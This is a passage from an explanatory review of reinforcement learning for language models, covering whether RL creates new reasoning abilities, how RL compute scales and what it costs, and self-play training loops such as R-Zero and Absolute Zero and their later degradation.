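The same approach works on more ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) links problems so that solving one requires the answer to another. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on linked pairs scored 69% on chains of three, compared with 40% after RL on separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78% and 58%. But RL has done much worse when a problem needs a new idea. In *OMEGA* (2025), accuracy stayed near zero in most settings on problems that needed a different strategy from the training problems.

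### How reliability can become a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that RL can create an ability just by making existing skills more reliable. In their example, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). Raising the success rate of each step to 70% raises the success rate on the whole problem to about 17%.

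The effect is larger for longer problems. With ten steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about 6 in a million to 2.8%, and pass@256 from 0.15% to 99.9%. The original model could already do each step, but almost nobody sampling it would have seen a complete solution.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by training models only on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then giving them expressions with two to five operations. The success rate on whole expressions correlated with the product of the success rates for their steps, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. This seems to contradict Yuan and colleagues' finding that practising single functions isn't enough. Perhaps the algebra models already knew how to work through an expression and were mainly held back by errors, while the string models hadn't learned to pass the result of one function to the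 next.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, had the most complete view of what a model had learned before RL, because they generated all of its pretraining data. They trained a small model on a made-up language in which rules replace a letter with a string, or the string with the letter. The RL task was to shrink a long string to a single letter by writing out each replacement, using at most 256 tokens. For the harder problems, a solution that applied one rule at a time would exceed that limit.

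The pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, the model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned shortcuts. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", it could turn "bae" straight into "a". Pretraining had included no such shortcuts. The shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 RL iterations and became more common than single-rule steps at about 12,500, so a short run would have ended before most of the change.

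But the shortcuts appeared only if the pretraining data had contained runs of several consecutive shrinking steps, and the same number of isolated steps wasn't enough.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a general language model, on simplifying logic circuits. At four levels where the problems were too long to solve step by step, the RL-trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems within 16 attempts. The original model rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. The trained model also correctly used a type of shortcut that training had never required, on 7 of the 9 circuits where the team tested this.

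This is strong evidence that RL can build new procedures out of familiar steps. However, the problems were hard mainly because of the limit on length. With a higher limit, the starting models might have solved many of them one step at a time. The experiments therefore don't show that RL can supply an idea the model lacks.

### Longer training and harder problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer RL would change their result. ProRL, a 2025 paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues that it does. According to Abdulsalam and colleagues, the paper claims that prolonged RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails to solve even in many attempts.

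*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a related report by the same team (Liu, Diao and colleagues), describes how to keep such a run going. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. Long runs often stall because the model's answers become too similar, which leaves GRPO with little to compare, so the team made sampling more random. Training also limited how far the model could move from a reference copy, and when progress stalled, the team replaced that copy with a more recent version of the model.

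Average scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from better formatting, because the original model put its answers between the wrong markers. On harder types of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. The report shows that long training can keep raising scores, but it gives no comparison at large *k*, so it can't show whether the model became able to solve a wider range of problems.

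Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a model in three rounds, concentrating on problems at the edge of its ability. In each round, they sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find problems the model could barely solve or not solve at all. They then fine-tuned it on 20 to 43 worked solutions to such problems, written by a teacher model, and ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

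Across five models and three mathematics tests, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the starting models. Ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, although it raised the score substantially for one model, Qwen3-8B.

Much of the improvement may come from the teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve, and Cai and colleagues didn't include a model trained only on the teacher's solutions in their main comparison. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% on the 2024 AIME and 3.3% on the 2025 AIME with a single attempt. If the test cut off its long answers, part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish sooner.

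### The decisions that RL changes

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the particular choices that make an RL-trained model better. RL had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then let the base model write the answers, but at every token they compared its top choice with the RL-trained model's. Where the two differed, they inserted the RL-trained model's choice. They also tried simpler changes:

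| What the team did to the base model | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% |
| Made every answer begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained model's answers usually do | 13.2% |
| Did the same, and used the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Used the RL-trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Inserted "Wait" according to a fixed rule | 4.5% |

When the RL-trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens and the base model wrote the rest, this recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL. Making the base model favour its most likely answers more strongly brought no consistent gain on these problems, so RL had done more than strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Inserting "Wait" at fixed points more than halved the score, so RL had not simply taught the model to use the word more often either. In the successful answers examined, about three-quarters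 of the tokens taken from the RL-trained model were ordinary words, many of them paraphrases.

The mixed system also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, while the base model solved 61.6% and the RL-trained model 61.4%. Its lead is statistically significant over the RL-trained model but narrowly misses significance over the base model. The RL-trained model's choices can therefore help on problems that model fails to solve. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that RL created new solutions, because the base model might occasionally have made the same choices by itself.

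### What counts as having an ability

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so blind guessing has a 23% chance of solving a given problem within 256 attempts and a 64% chance within 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for 5 of 6 AIME problems, though the AIME sample is tiny. Guessing probably doesn't explain the main result, because base models also caught up in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

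Pass@k also gives each model the same number of attempts, even if one uses more computation per attempt. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the RL-trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248, so the base model could make about 256 attempts with the computation the RL-trained model used for 128. With those numbers of attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the RL-trained model 57.1%. But a user benefits from 256 attempts only if something can pick out the right one. Without a verifier, the score for a single attempt matters much more.

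It is unclear how far any of this applies to frontier models. The largest model in Yue and colleagues' study had 32 billion parameters, and most of the other experiments used models with 8 billion or fewer. OpenAI's proofs of long-open problems show what its trained models can do, but outsiders can't sample the base models to find out how much RL added.

The dispute is also partly about what counts as an ability. A base model that solves a problem once in a million attempts would need about 690,000 attempts for an even chance of success. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would spell out a solution given enough attempts, so it makes little sense to call something an ability without limiting the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues propose counting a problem as beyond a model if the model solves it in less than 2.3% of attempts, and as within its ability if it solves it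 in at least 12.5%. Raising a success rate from 1% to 50% creates an ability by that standard, but only makes an existing one more reliable by Yue and colleagues' standard.

Whether gains compound depends less on whether an ability is new than on whether the next round of training can learn from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, only about one in 62,500 GRPO groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. If RL raises the success rate to 1%, the next round will have enough correct answers to learn from.

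Cai and colleagues' three rounds give a rough idea of how long this continues. For three of their models, they counted how many of 1,948 training problems remained unsolved after 256 attempts:

| Model | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 49 | 46 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 113 | 41 | 43 | 45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88 | 71 | 58 | 48 |

The two Qwen2.5 models made nearly all their progress in the first round. Qwen3-8B kept improving, but by fewer problems each time (17, then 13, then 10). The gains shrank even though a teacher gave fresh help in each round, but the problems left at the end were presumably the hardest.

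## What reinforcement learning costs and how its returns change with scale

Since 2024, AI companies have greatly increased the compute they use for RL, and their models have become much better at reasoning. But RL takes a lot of compute relative to what the model learns, because an attempt at a hard problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens and receive a single score. This inefficiency was less obvious at first because companies used so little compute for RL.

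### One mark for ten thousand tokens

An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a fair coin toss carries one bit. Pretraining loss is the same quantity calculated with the natural logarithm. If a model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.8, the word carries 0.32 bits when it appears, compared with 5.6 bits at a probability of 0.02. Chinchilla's average loss of 1.97 is about 2.8 bits per token. Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives a similar figure of about 3 bits for most of pretraining, and at most 16 at the start.

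Suppose the model writes a 10,000-token answer and a verifier marks it right or wrong. If the model succeeds half the time, the mark carries one bit of information. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a success carries 6.6 bits, but successes are so rare that the average mark carries only 0.08 bits.

| What the model trains on | Bits, at most | Bits per 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens of text | 28,000 | 28,000 |
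| A 10,000-token attempt with a 50% chance of success | 1 | 1 |
| A 10,000-token attempt with a 1% chance of success | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A million-token attempt with a 50% chance of success | 1 | 0.01 |

The last row uses Ord's rough guess at how much a model writes during a software task that takes a person an hour and a half. RL tokens also take more compute, because the model has to generate them before it can train on them. Wolfe points out in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* that generating them takes most of the compute.

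The marks for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers carried at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.7 megabytes, not counting the separate reward for format. At 3 bits per token, the text used to pretrain its base model carried about 5.5 terabytes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the RL run used 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. RL therefore supplied about 300,000 times less information per unit of compute, yet it raised the model's AIME score about fivefold.

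Some bits are much more useful than others. Most of the information in text is unpredictability that no model could remove. In the refitted scaling law, only about 0.23 of Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token are above this minimum. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, to use Ord's example, is of little use, but knowing whether an attempt at a task succeeded is nearly always useful for that task. A pretrained model may also need only a few bits to learn which of its existing methods work.

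Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits breadth rather than depth. Pretraining on all kinds of text taught models many skills that nobody had planned, while RL may improve mainly the skills it targets.

Scoring the intermediate steps would provide more bits of information per attempt. But *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) notes that the models that score those steps use additional compute.

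### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what additional RL buys. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. They fitted this curve to the share of test answers that were correct:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

*R₀* is the score before RL, *C* is the compute spent, and *A* is the ceiling the score would approach with unlimited compute. *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the score rises.

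For their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, the fitted values were A = 64.5%, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. If the model started at 25%, which is an assumption made here for illustration, the curve gives these scores:

| GPU-hours | Score | Gain from the last doubling | Gain per extra 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,250 | 36.0% | – | – |
| 12,500 | 47.0% | 11.0 points | 1.8 points |
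| 25,000 | 56.7% | 9.7 points | 0.8 points |
| 50,000 | 61.7% | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |
| 100,000 | 63.6% | 1.9 points | 0.04 points |
| 200,000 | 64.2% | 0.6 points | 0.006 points |

Near the ceiling, each doubling of compute divides the remaining gap by about 3.2 (2^1.7). Ten times the compute closes 98% of the gap, whereas in pretraining it cuts the removable loss by only about a third. RL on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore approaches its limit quickly, after which more compute adds little. That puts a single run in the "shrinking gains" row.

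The ceiling is a well-tested extrapolation. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely matched the next 50,000. A power law fitted to the same early data gave a ceiling of 100%, while the actual run levelled off at around 65%.

### What raises the ceiling

To get past the ceiling, something other than the length of the run has to change. Three changes raised it by more than the study's error margin of about 2 points:

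| Change | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61% | 2,542 |
| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 71% | 4,242 |
| Longer answers, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger batches, 2,048 instead of 768 | 64.5% | 10,909 |

Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but gave better final results, so relying on a short trial would have led to the worse choice. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

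Two technical changes also raised the ceiling in the first round of tests. One was more precise arithmetic. RL systems use one program to write answers and another to train on them, and the two can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the ratio ρ in GRPO's formula. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

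The other was the loss function. GRPO's clipping can drop a token from the update once its probability has changed too much. Wolfe explains that the dropped tokens include rare but important ones such as "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning. A newer loss, CISPO, keeps every token and caps its weight instead.

Other choices, such as how the program averages the loss over answers, how it rescales rewards and whether it penalises long answers, mainly affected speed. The paper is inconsistent about two more, the choice of problems and the method for overlapping writing with training. Its abstract lists both as affecting only speed, but in one test, dropping problems that the model already solved 90% of the time raised the ceiling. According to an appendix, the overlapping method raised it too.

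These distinctions mattered less in the final tests, in which Khatri and colleagues removed one technical improvement at a time from the finished recipe. The ceilings stayed within the error margin, and the main difference was speed. Perhaps several of the changes fix the same instability, so any one of them can be dropped once the others are in place. Precision still helped when they repeated the test on the larger model.

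With the total batch size fixed, 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts per problem gave nearly the same curve. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts grows with compute, but only up to a limit that depends on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty.

### Larger models and repeated problems

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared models of very different sizes. They applied GRPO to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 mathematics problems, and measured *L*, the share of 500 test problems that each model got wrong. Their formula is

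log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

*N* is the number of parameters, *E(N)* sets the starting level, and *k* is how fast the model learns. If *k* were 0.1, ten times the compute would remove about a fifth of the errors, cutting an error rate of 60% to 48%. Another tenfold increase would cut it to 38%.

Larger models learned faster, but *k* levelled off above 32 billion parameters. With small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps for the same compute. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

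Unlike Khatri and colleagues' curve, Tan and colleagues' power law has no ceiling short of a perfect score, most likely because their runs ended before they would have levelled off. A power law also fitted the early part of the 100,000-hour run but mispredicted the rest. Tan and colleagues' formula is therefore more useful for comparing models of different sizes than for predicting the score a model will reach after a long run.

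The shape of the curve also depends on the measure, because a percentage has to flatten as it approaches 100. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs on two video games and converted their scores to Elo ratings. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the ratings by 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, and the fitted law had no ceiling. The raw scores were much harder to extrapolate.

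Tan and colleagues also tested the effect of repeating problems. For the same total amount of training, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, but using each one 100 times led to overfitting. Text loses its value after far fewer repetitions in pretraining, plausibly because in reinforcement learning the model writes new answers on every pass and only the question is repeated.

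The improvement was narrow, as we would expect from Ord's argument about breadth. Training on mathematics helped with other mathematics tests, from school problems to the AIME, but barely helped with programming or science questions. The larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

The best-known estimate for frontier models comes from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, which starts from the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots AIME accuracy against RL compute and the other against inference compute, which the model uses when it answers a question. Compute varies about a hundredfold in each chart.

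Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line is roughly half as steep, so the same improvement requires about twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times more inference compute requires 10,000 times more RL compute.

He also checked a later OpenAI chart covering a longer range, in which accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grows 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. The 10,000 is a round number. For a rise from 20% to 80%, the slope of the first chart implies about a 4,300-fold increase in compute, and the slope of the second about 7,400-fold.

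Ord also compared finished models. OpenAI's o3 had about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score, which agrees with the rule. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests. But Ord infers from the rule itself that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute, so this second comparison can't confirm the rule.

His comparison with pretraining is bleaker. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one such step takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so it would take about a million times more RL compute. This figure combines several rough estimates from different systems, so it is much less reliable than the slopes.

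If RL scales so badly, its rapid progress needs explaining. Ord's answer is that companies began with very little of it. Suppose RL initially took 1% as much compute as pretraining:

| RL compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

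The first tenfold increase adds 9% to the total and the third multiplies it by 5.5, but on a logarithmic curve both produce the same improvement. In November 2025, Ord expected RL to deliver perhaps another jump or two in reasoning before it became too expensive to scale much further.

He thinks RL has mainly let models make good use of longer reasoning. In his comparison of two Claude models, the reasoning model did only slightly better than its predecessor at the same length, and most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times longer. Users have to pay for those extra tokens every time they use the model.

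### Better algorithms, better base models and lasting gains

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that more inference is often a cheaper way to improve results than more RL, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because the charts have few points and outsiders don't know the details behind them. The reply also objects that the horizontal axes have no numbers, but Ord's paper reproduces a version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which confirms the hundredfold range.

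A stronger objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, multiplying compute by the same factor improved their recipe more than twice as much as GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a tiny part of the budget, so the o1 and o3 charts may reflect a period when RL was unusually inefficient. But a better algorithm changes the curve only once, so researchers would have to keep finding improvements to keep returns from shrinking.

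Ord linked the poor slope to the shortage of information in RL. A commenter on the forum version of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, points out a gap in this argument. If RL needed 10,000 times more compute than pretraining at every stage, its curve would shift sideways but keep the same slope. The slope would worsen only if the disadvantage grew during training, which could happen if models move on to longer tasks, where each reward is spread over more tokens.

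Better base models help too. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, that learned chess from records of human games and then practised on puzzles with RL. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those that had seen more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL. A mathematics model with 1 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

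Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes a similar result at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Reducing the pretraining loss of Cursor's model improved the results of RL. Ord's slopes may therefore understate what RL can do for the next generation of models. But better pretraining costs money, so the improvement is still a bought gain.

RL also has a financial advantage over inference, because a company pays for training only once. If ten times as much RL cuts the tokens needed for a given result to a third, as Ord estimates, it saves two-thirds of the cost of running the model. Going from 0.1 to 1 times the pretraining compute costs an extra 0.9 times the cost of pretraining, so it pays for itself if the company would otherwise spend more than 1.35 times the cost of pretraining on running the model. The next tenfold increase costs an extra 9 times the cost of pretraining,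 and the break-even point rises to 13.5 times. A widely used model might justify that, but each further tenfold increase needs ten times as much use.

This calculation assumes that the older model could reach the same result by reasoning for longer, which isn't always true. Another commenter on the essay argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, and doubted that the pretrained version of Grok 4 could match the finished model even with 100 times more inference. Ord replied that he had already counted the ability to use longer reasoning among RL's benefits, but that users still have to pay for that reasoning. Both points can be true, because RL can make new tasks possible while leaving them expensive.

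Abilities gained through reinforcement learning may not stay expensive for long. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, because of better chips, shorter reasoning and small models trained on the outputs of large ones. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could reach a similar score with about 5 million tokens, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may overstate the ability of these small models, which tend to be more brittle in other uses.

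### RL's share of the budget

Companies publish few exact figures, but those available suggest that RL's share of training compute has risen rapidly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL took 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that its RL used about as much compute as its pretraining. Ord believed in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point.

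Cursor has gone further. In *Introducing Composer 1.5*, it reports scaling RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model and using more compute for post-training than was used to pretrain the model. The compute comparison covers all post-training, so RL's exact share is unclear. Cursor's model specialises in programming, which is easier to check automatically than most work, so the balance may differ for a general model.

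There is no reason to think RL should take over the whole compute budget. Shen and colleagues estimate that the best share for RL rises with total compute, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter chess model to 28% for one with 680 million. Those models are far too small to give a target for frontier training, but the results show that pretraining remains worthwhile because lower pretraining loss makes RL more productive.

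Once RL takes up a large share of training compute, RL compute can't grow much faster than the total. Suppose a company's training compute grows fivefold in a year while RL's share rises from 10% to 50%. RL compute then grows 25-fold. If total compute grows fivefold again the next year and RL's share stays at 50%, RL compute grows only fivefold. At the slope in OpenAI's charts, about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, the annual gain would fall from 22 points to 11.

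Overall progress shows no such slowdown so far. Sixteen months after Grok 4, Claude Fable 5.2's record score was above the trend on Epoch AI's capabilities index. But other sources of progress may have made up for falling returns from RL. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same base model, so post-training drove OpenAI's gains for 18 months. It adds that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, which would give it another way to improve.

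A larger RL budget also needs a larger supply of problems that the model can't yet solve reliably, because reusing the same problems helps only for a while.

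## Language models that set and mark their own tasks

Reinforcement learning can run out of useful problems to train on, but a language model can write new ones. In language-model self-play, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and reinforcement learning trains both. Small models have gained several points on mathematics tests this way. But most of the gain comes in the first round or two, and running the loop for long without outside help tends to make the model worse.

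### One round of the loop

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, describe a loop that starts with two copies of one pretrained model and no problems at all. Each round has two halves:

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. There is no answer key, so the program treats the most common answer as correct. The proposer's reward depends on *p*, the share of the ten answers that match it. GRPO updates the proposer while the solver stays fixed.
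2. The updated proposer writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. GRPO then trains the solver on them, with a reward of 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other.

Leaving repetition aside, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

If five of the ten answers agree, *p* is 0.5 and the reward is 1. If nine agree, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If three agree, the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6. The proposer's reward is therefore highest for questions that the solver seems to get right about half the time.

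Those questions also suit GRPO, which learns from differences between the rewards in a group. If *p* is the probability of a right answer, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.09 when *p* is 0.9. A good proposer therefore plays the same role as an evenly matched opponent in Go.

To discourage repetition, the program clusters similarly worded questions in each batch and subtracts each cluster's share of the batch from the reward for every question in it. A question that would have earned 1 earns 0.8 if its cluster makes up a fifth of the batch.

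### Loops with an outside check

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps a verifier. One model both sets and solves tasks about short Python programs. As proposer, it writes a program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. In the last case, the solver sees only half the examples, and the computer tests its program on the rest.

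For example, a program might reverse a list and then drop the first item of the result, so the input 1, 2, 3 gives 2, 1. If the task is to find an input that gives 5, 4, the solver could answer 4, 5 followed by any third number, such as 4, 5, 9. The computer checks the answer by running the program on it, so it can accept solutions that the proposer did not produce.

In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the share of the solver's answers that are correct, but the reward is zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails. This favours harder tasks than R-Zero's formula does, since a *p* of one in eight earns 0.875 instead of 0.25. In R-Zero, *p* is only the share of answers that agree, whether or not they are correct.

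Absolute Zero raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 human-written mathematics problems, scored 48.6. Most of the improvement was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training task was about code. The gain grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

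The "zero" in the name applies only to this last stage of training. The Qwen model had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. The results also depend heavily on the starting model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same method gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points from ordinary RL on human-written problems. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, also compared two released Absolute Zero models with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size that had gone through Qwen's ordinary post-training. The ordinary model did better on four of five reasoning tests and about as well or better on the fifth. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the models had different training histories, but it suggests that ordinary post-training can also provide much of what Absolute Zero adds to a base model.

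Other verifiers can replace the Python interpreter. AlphaProof practised on variants of a hard problem in a loop of this kind, with Lean as the verifier. In software repair, a proposer can break a working program for the solver to fix, and the program's tests check the repair. In SPIRAL, the model plays games against itself, and the rules determine the winner. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 47.0 for SPIRAL on a set of seven mathematics tests, compared with 42.6 for its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base.

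Tasks for agents, which act step by step in an environment, are harder to write because the proposer may lack information about what is possible there. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer first explores the environment and then carries out a task itself. The program saves the environment's final state, and the solver succeeds if it reaches that state from the same starting point. The solver earns partial credit for reaching states saved along the way, so GRPO can improve the solver even from a group of attempts that all fail, as long as some got further than others.

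On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, an agent with 30 billion parameters completed 59.7% of tasks after this training. It completed 62.7% when trained by RL on human-written tasks instead, but generating the data for AppWorld took five months of human effort. In all three environments tested, agents did better after RL on human-written tasks if they had first trained by self-play. People still had to build the environments, and the proposer can set only tasks that it has just managed to do.

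A loop can also be used on a single problem. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Self-Play*, gave an 8-billion-parameter model one hard programming problem at a time and no way to check its solutions. The proposer wrote easier, related problems with its own solutions, and a Python interpreter ran those solutions to produce tests. One target problem was to find, for each number in a list, the largest common divisor of any group of *K* numbers that includes it. The proposer's practice problems included finding the largest integer that divides at least *K* numbers in the list and counting how many numbers each divisor divides.

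After practising, the model's share of correct solutions to the target problems rose by 35 percentage points, except on problems that the original model almost never solved. As in the experiments on whether RL creates new abilities, training could combine abilities the model already had, but it needed some initial success.

### Loops that mark themselves

R-Zero has no verifier, so its solver answers each question several times and the most common answer is treated as correct. This relies on correct answers, which tend to agree more often than mistakes do. If a solver is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread over many different answers, the most common answer will usually be correct, making it much more reliable than a single attempt.

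The *R-Zero* project page gives the average score on seven mathematics tests after each round:

| | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| Solver trained on questions from an untrained proposer | 44.4 | 51.9 |
| Round 1 | 48.1 | 53.4 |
| Round 2 | 48.4 | 53.8 |
| Round 3 | 49.1 | 54.7 |

The first round produced 84% of the smaller model's total gain and 76% of the larger one's, which fits the "shrinking gains" row. Nearly half of the 8-billion-parameter model's gain also appeared when the proposer was not trained, so practising on any reasonable questions helped, even if they had not adapted to the solver.

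Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the project page shows the smaller model rising from 37.4 to 51.5. In the revised paper, the same model scores 50.6 before training, and the gain is 5 points instead of 14. The mathematics gain also shrank when *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a team that included R-Zero's lead author. R-Zero again peaked at 49.1, but the untrained model scored 46.2 instead of 42.6, so the gain was 2.9 points, less than half the original 6.5. Base models often don't present answers in the expected form, so training that teaches them to do so can raise their mathematics scores without making them better at mathematics.

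R-Zero still did better on these tests than Absolute Zero (46.4) or SPIRAL (47.0) in Li, He and colleagues' comparison. Its marking is less reliable, but it practises mathematics directly, while the other two practise code and games and depend on the skill carrying over to mathematics. The harm from unreliable marking appears later.

### What happens after the peak

Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, but of the solver's ten answers, four are 12, five are 18 and one is something else. The program records 18 as correct because it is the most common answer, and trains the solver to give it more often. In the next round, 18 leads by a wider margin. *CoVerRL* calls this the consensus trap. Training makes the answers more consistent, and the program then treats that consistency as evidence that they are right.

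R-Zero's labels get worse over time. VentureBeat reports that, judged by a stronger model, the accuracy of its majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third, as the questions got harder. The solver's scores also fall eventually. Huang and colleagues found that a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored highest after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and fell by 2.6 points in the fourth. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found that gains also levelled off with a related method that trains on a model's own labels. Models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters gained 3.2 and 5.3 points by the third round, and then little or nothing.

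Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for much longer, on a 4-billion-parameter model. They sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out problems at several points:

| Round | Correct with one attempt | Solved at least once in eight | Different correct methods per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
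| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

The paper's figures show a drop of almost five points by round 8, though the paper dates the decline from round 9. By the end, the model had lost a third of its peak accuracy and nearly half of its different ways of reaching a correct answer, a pattern that resembles model collapse.
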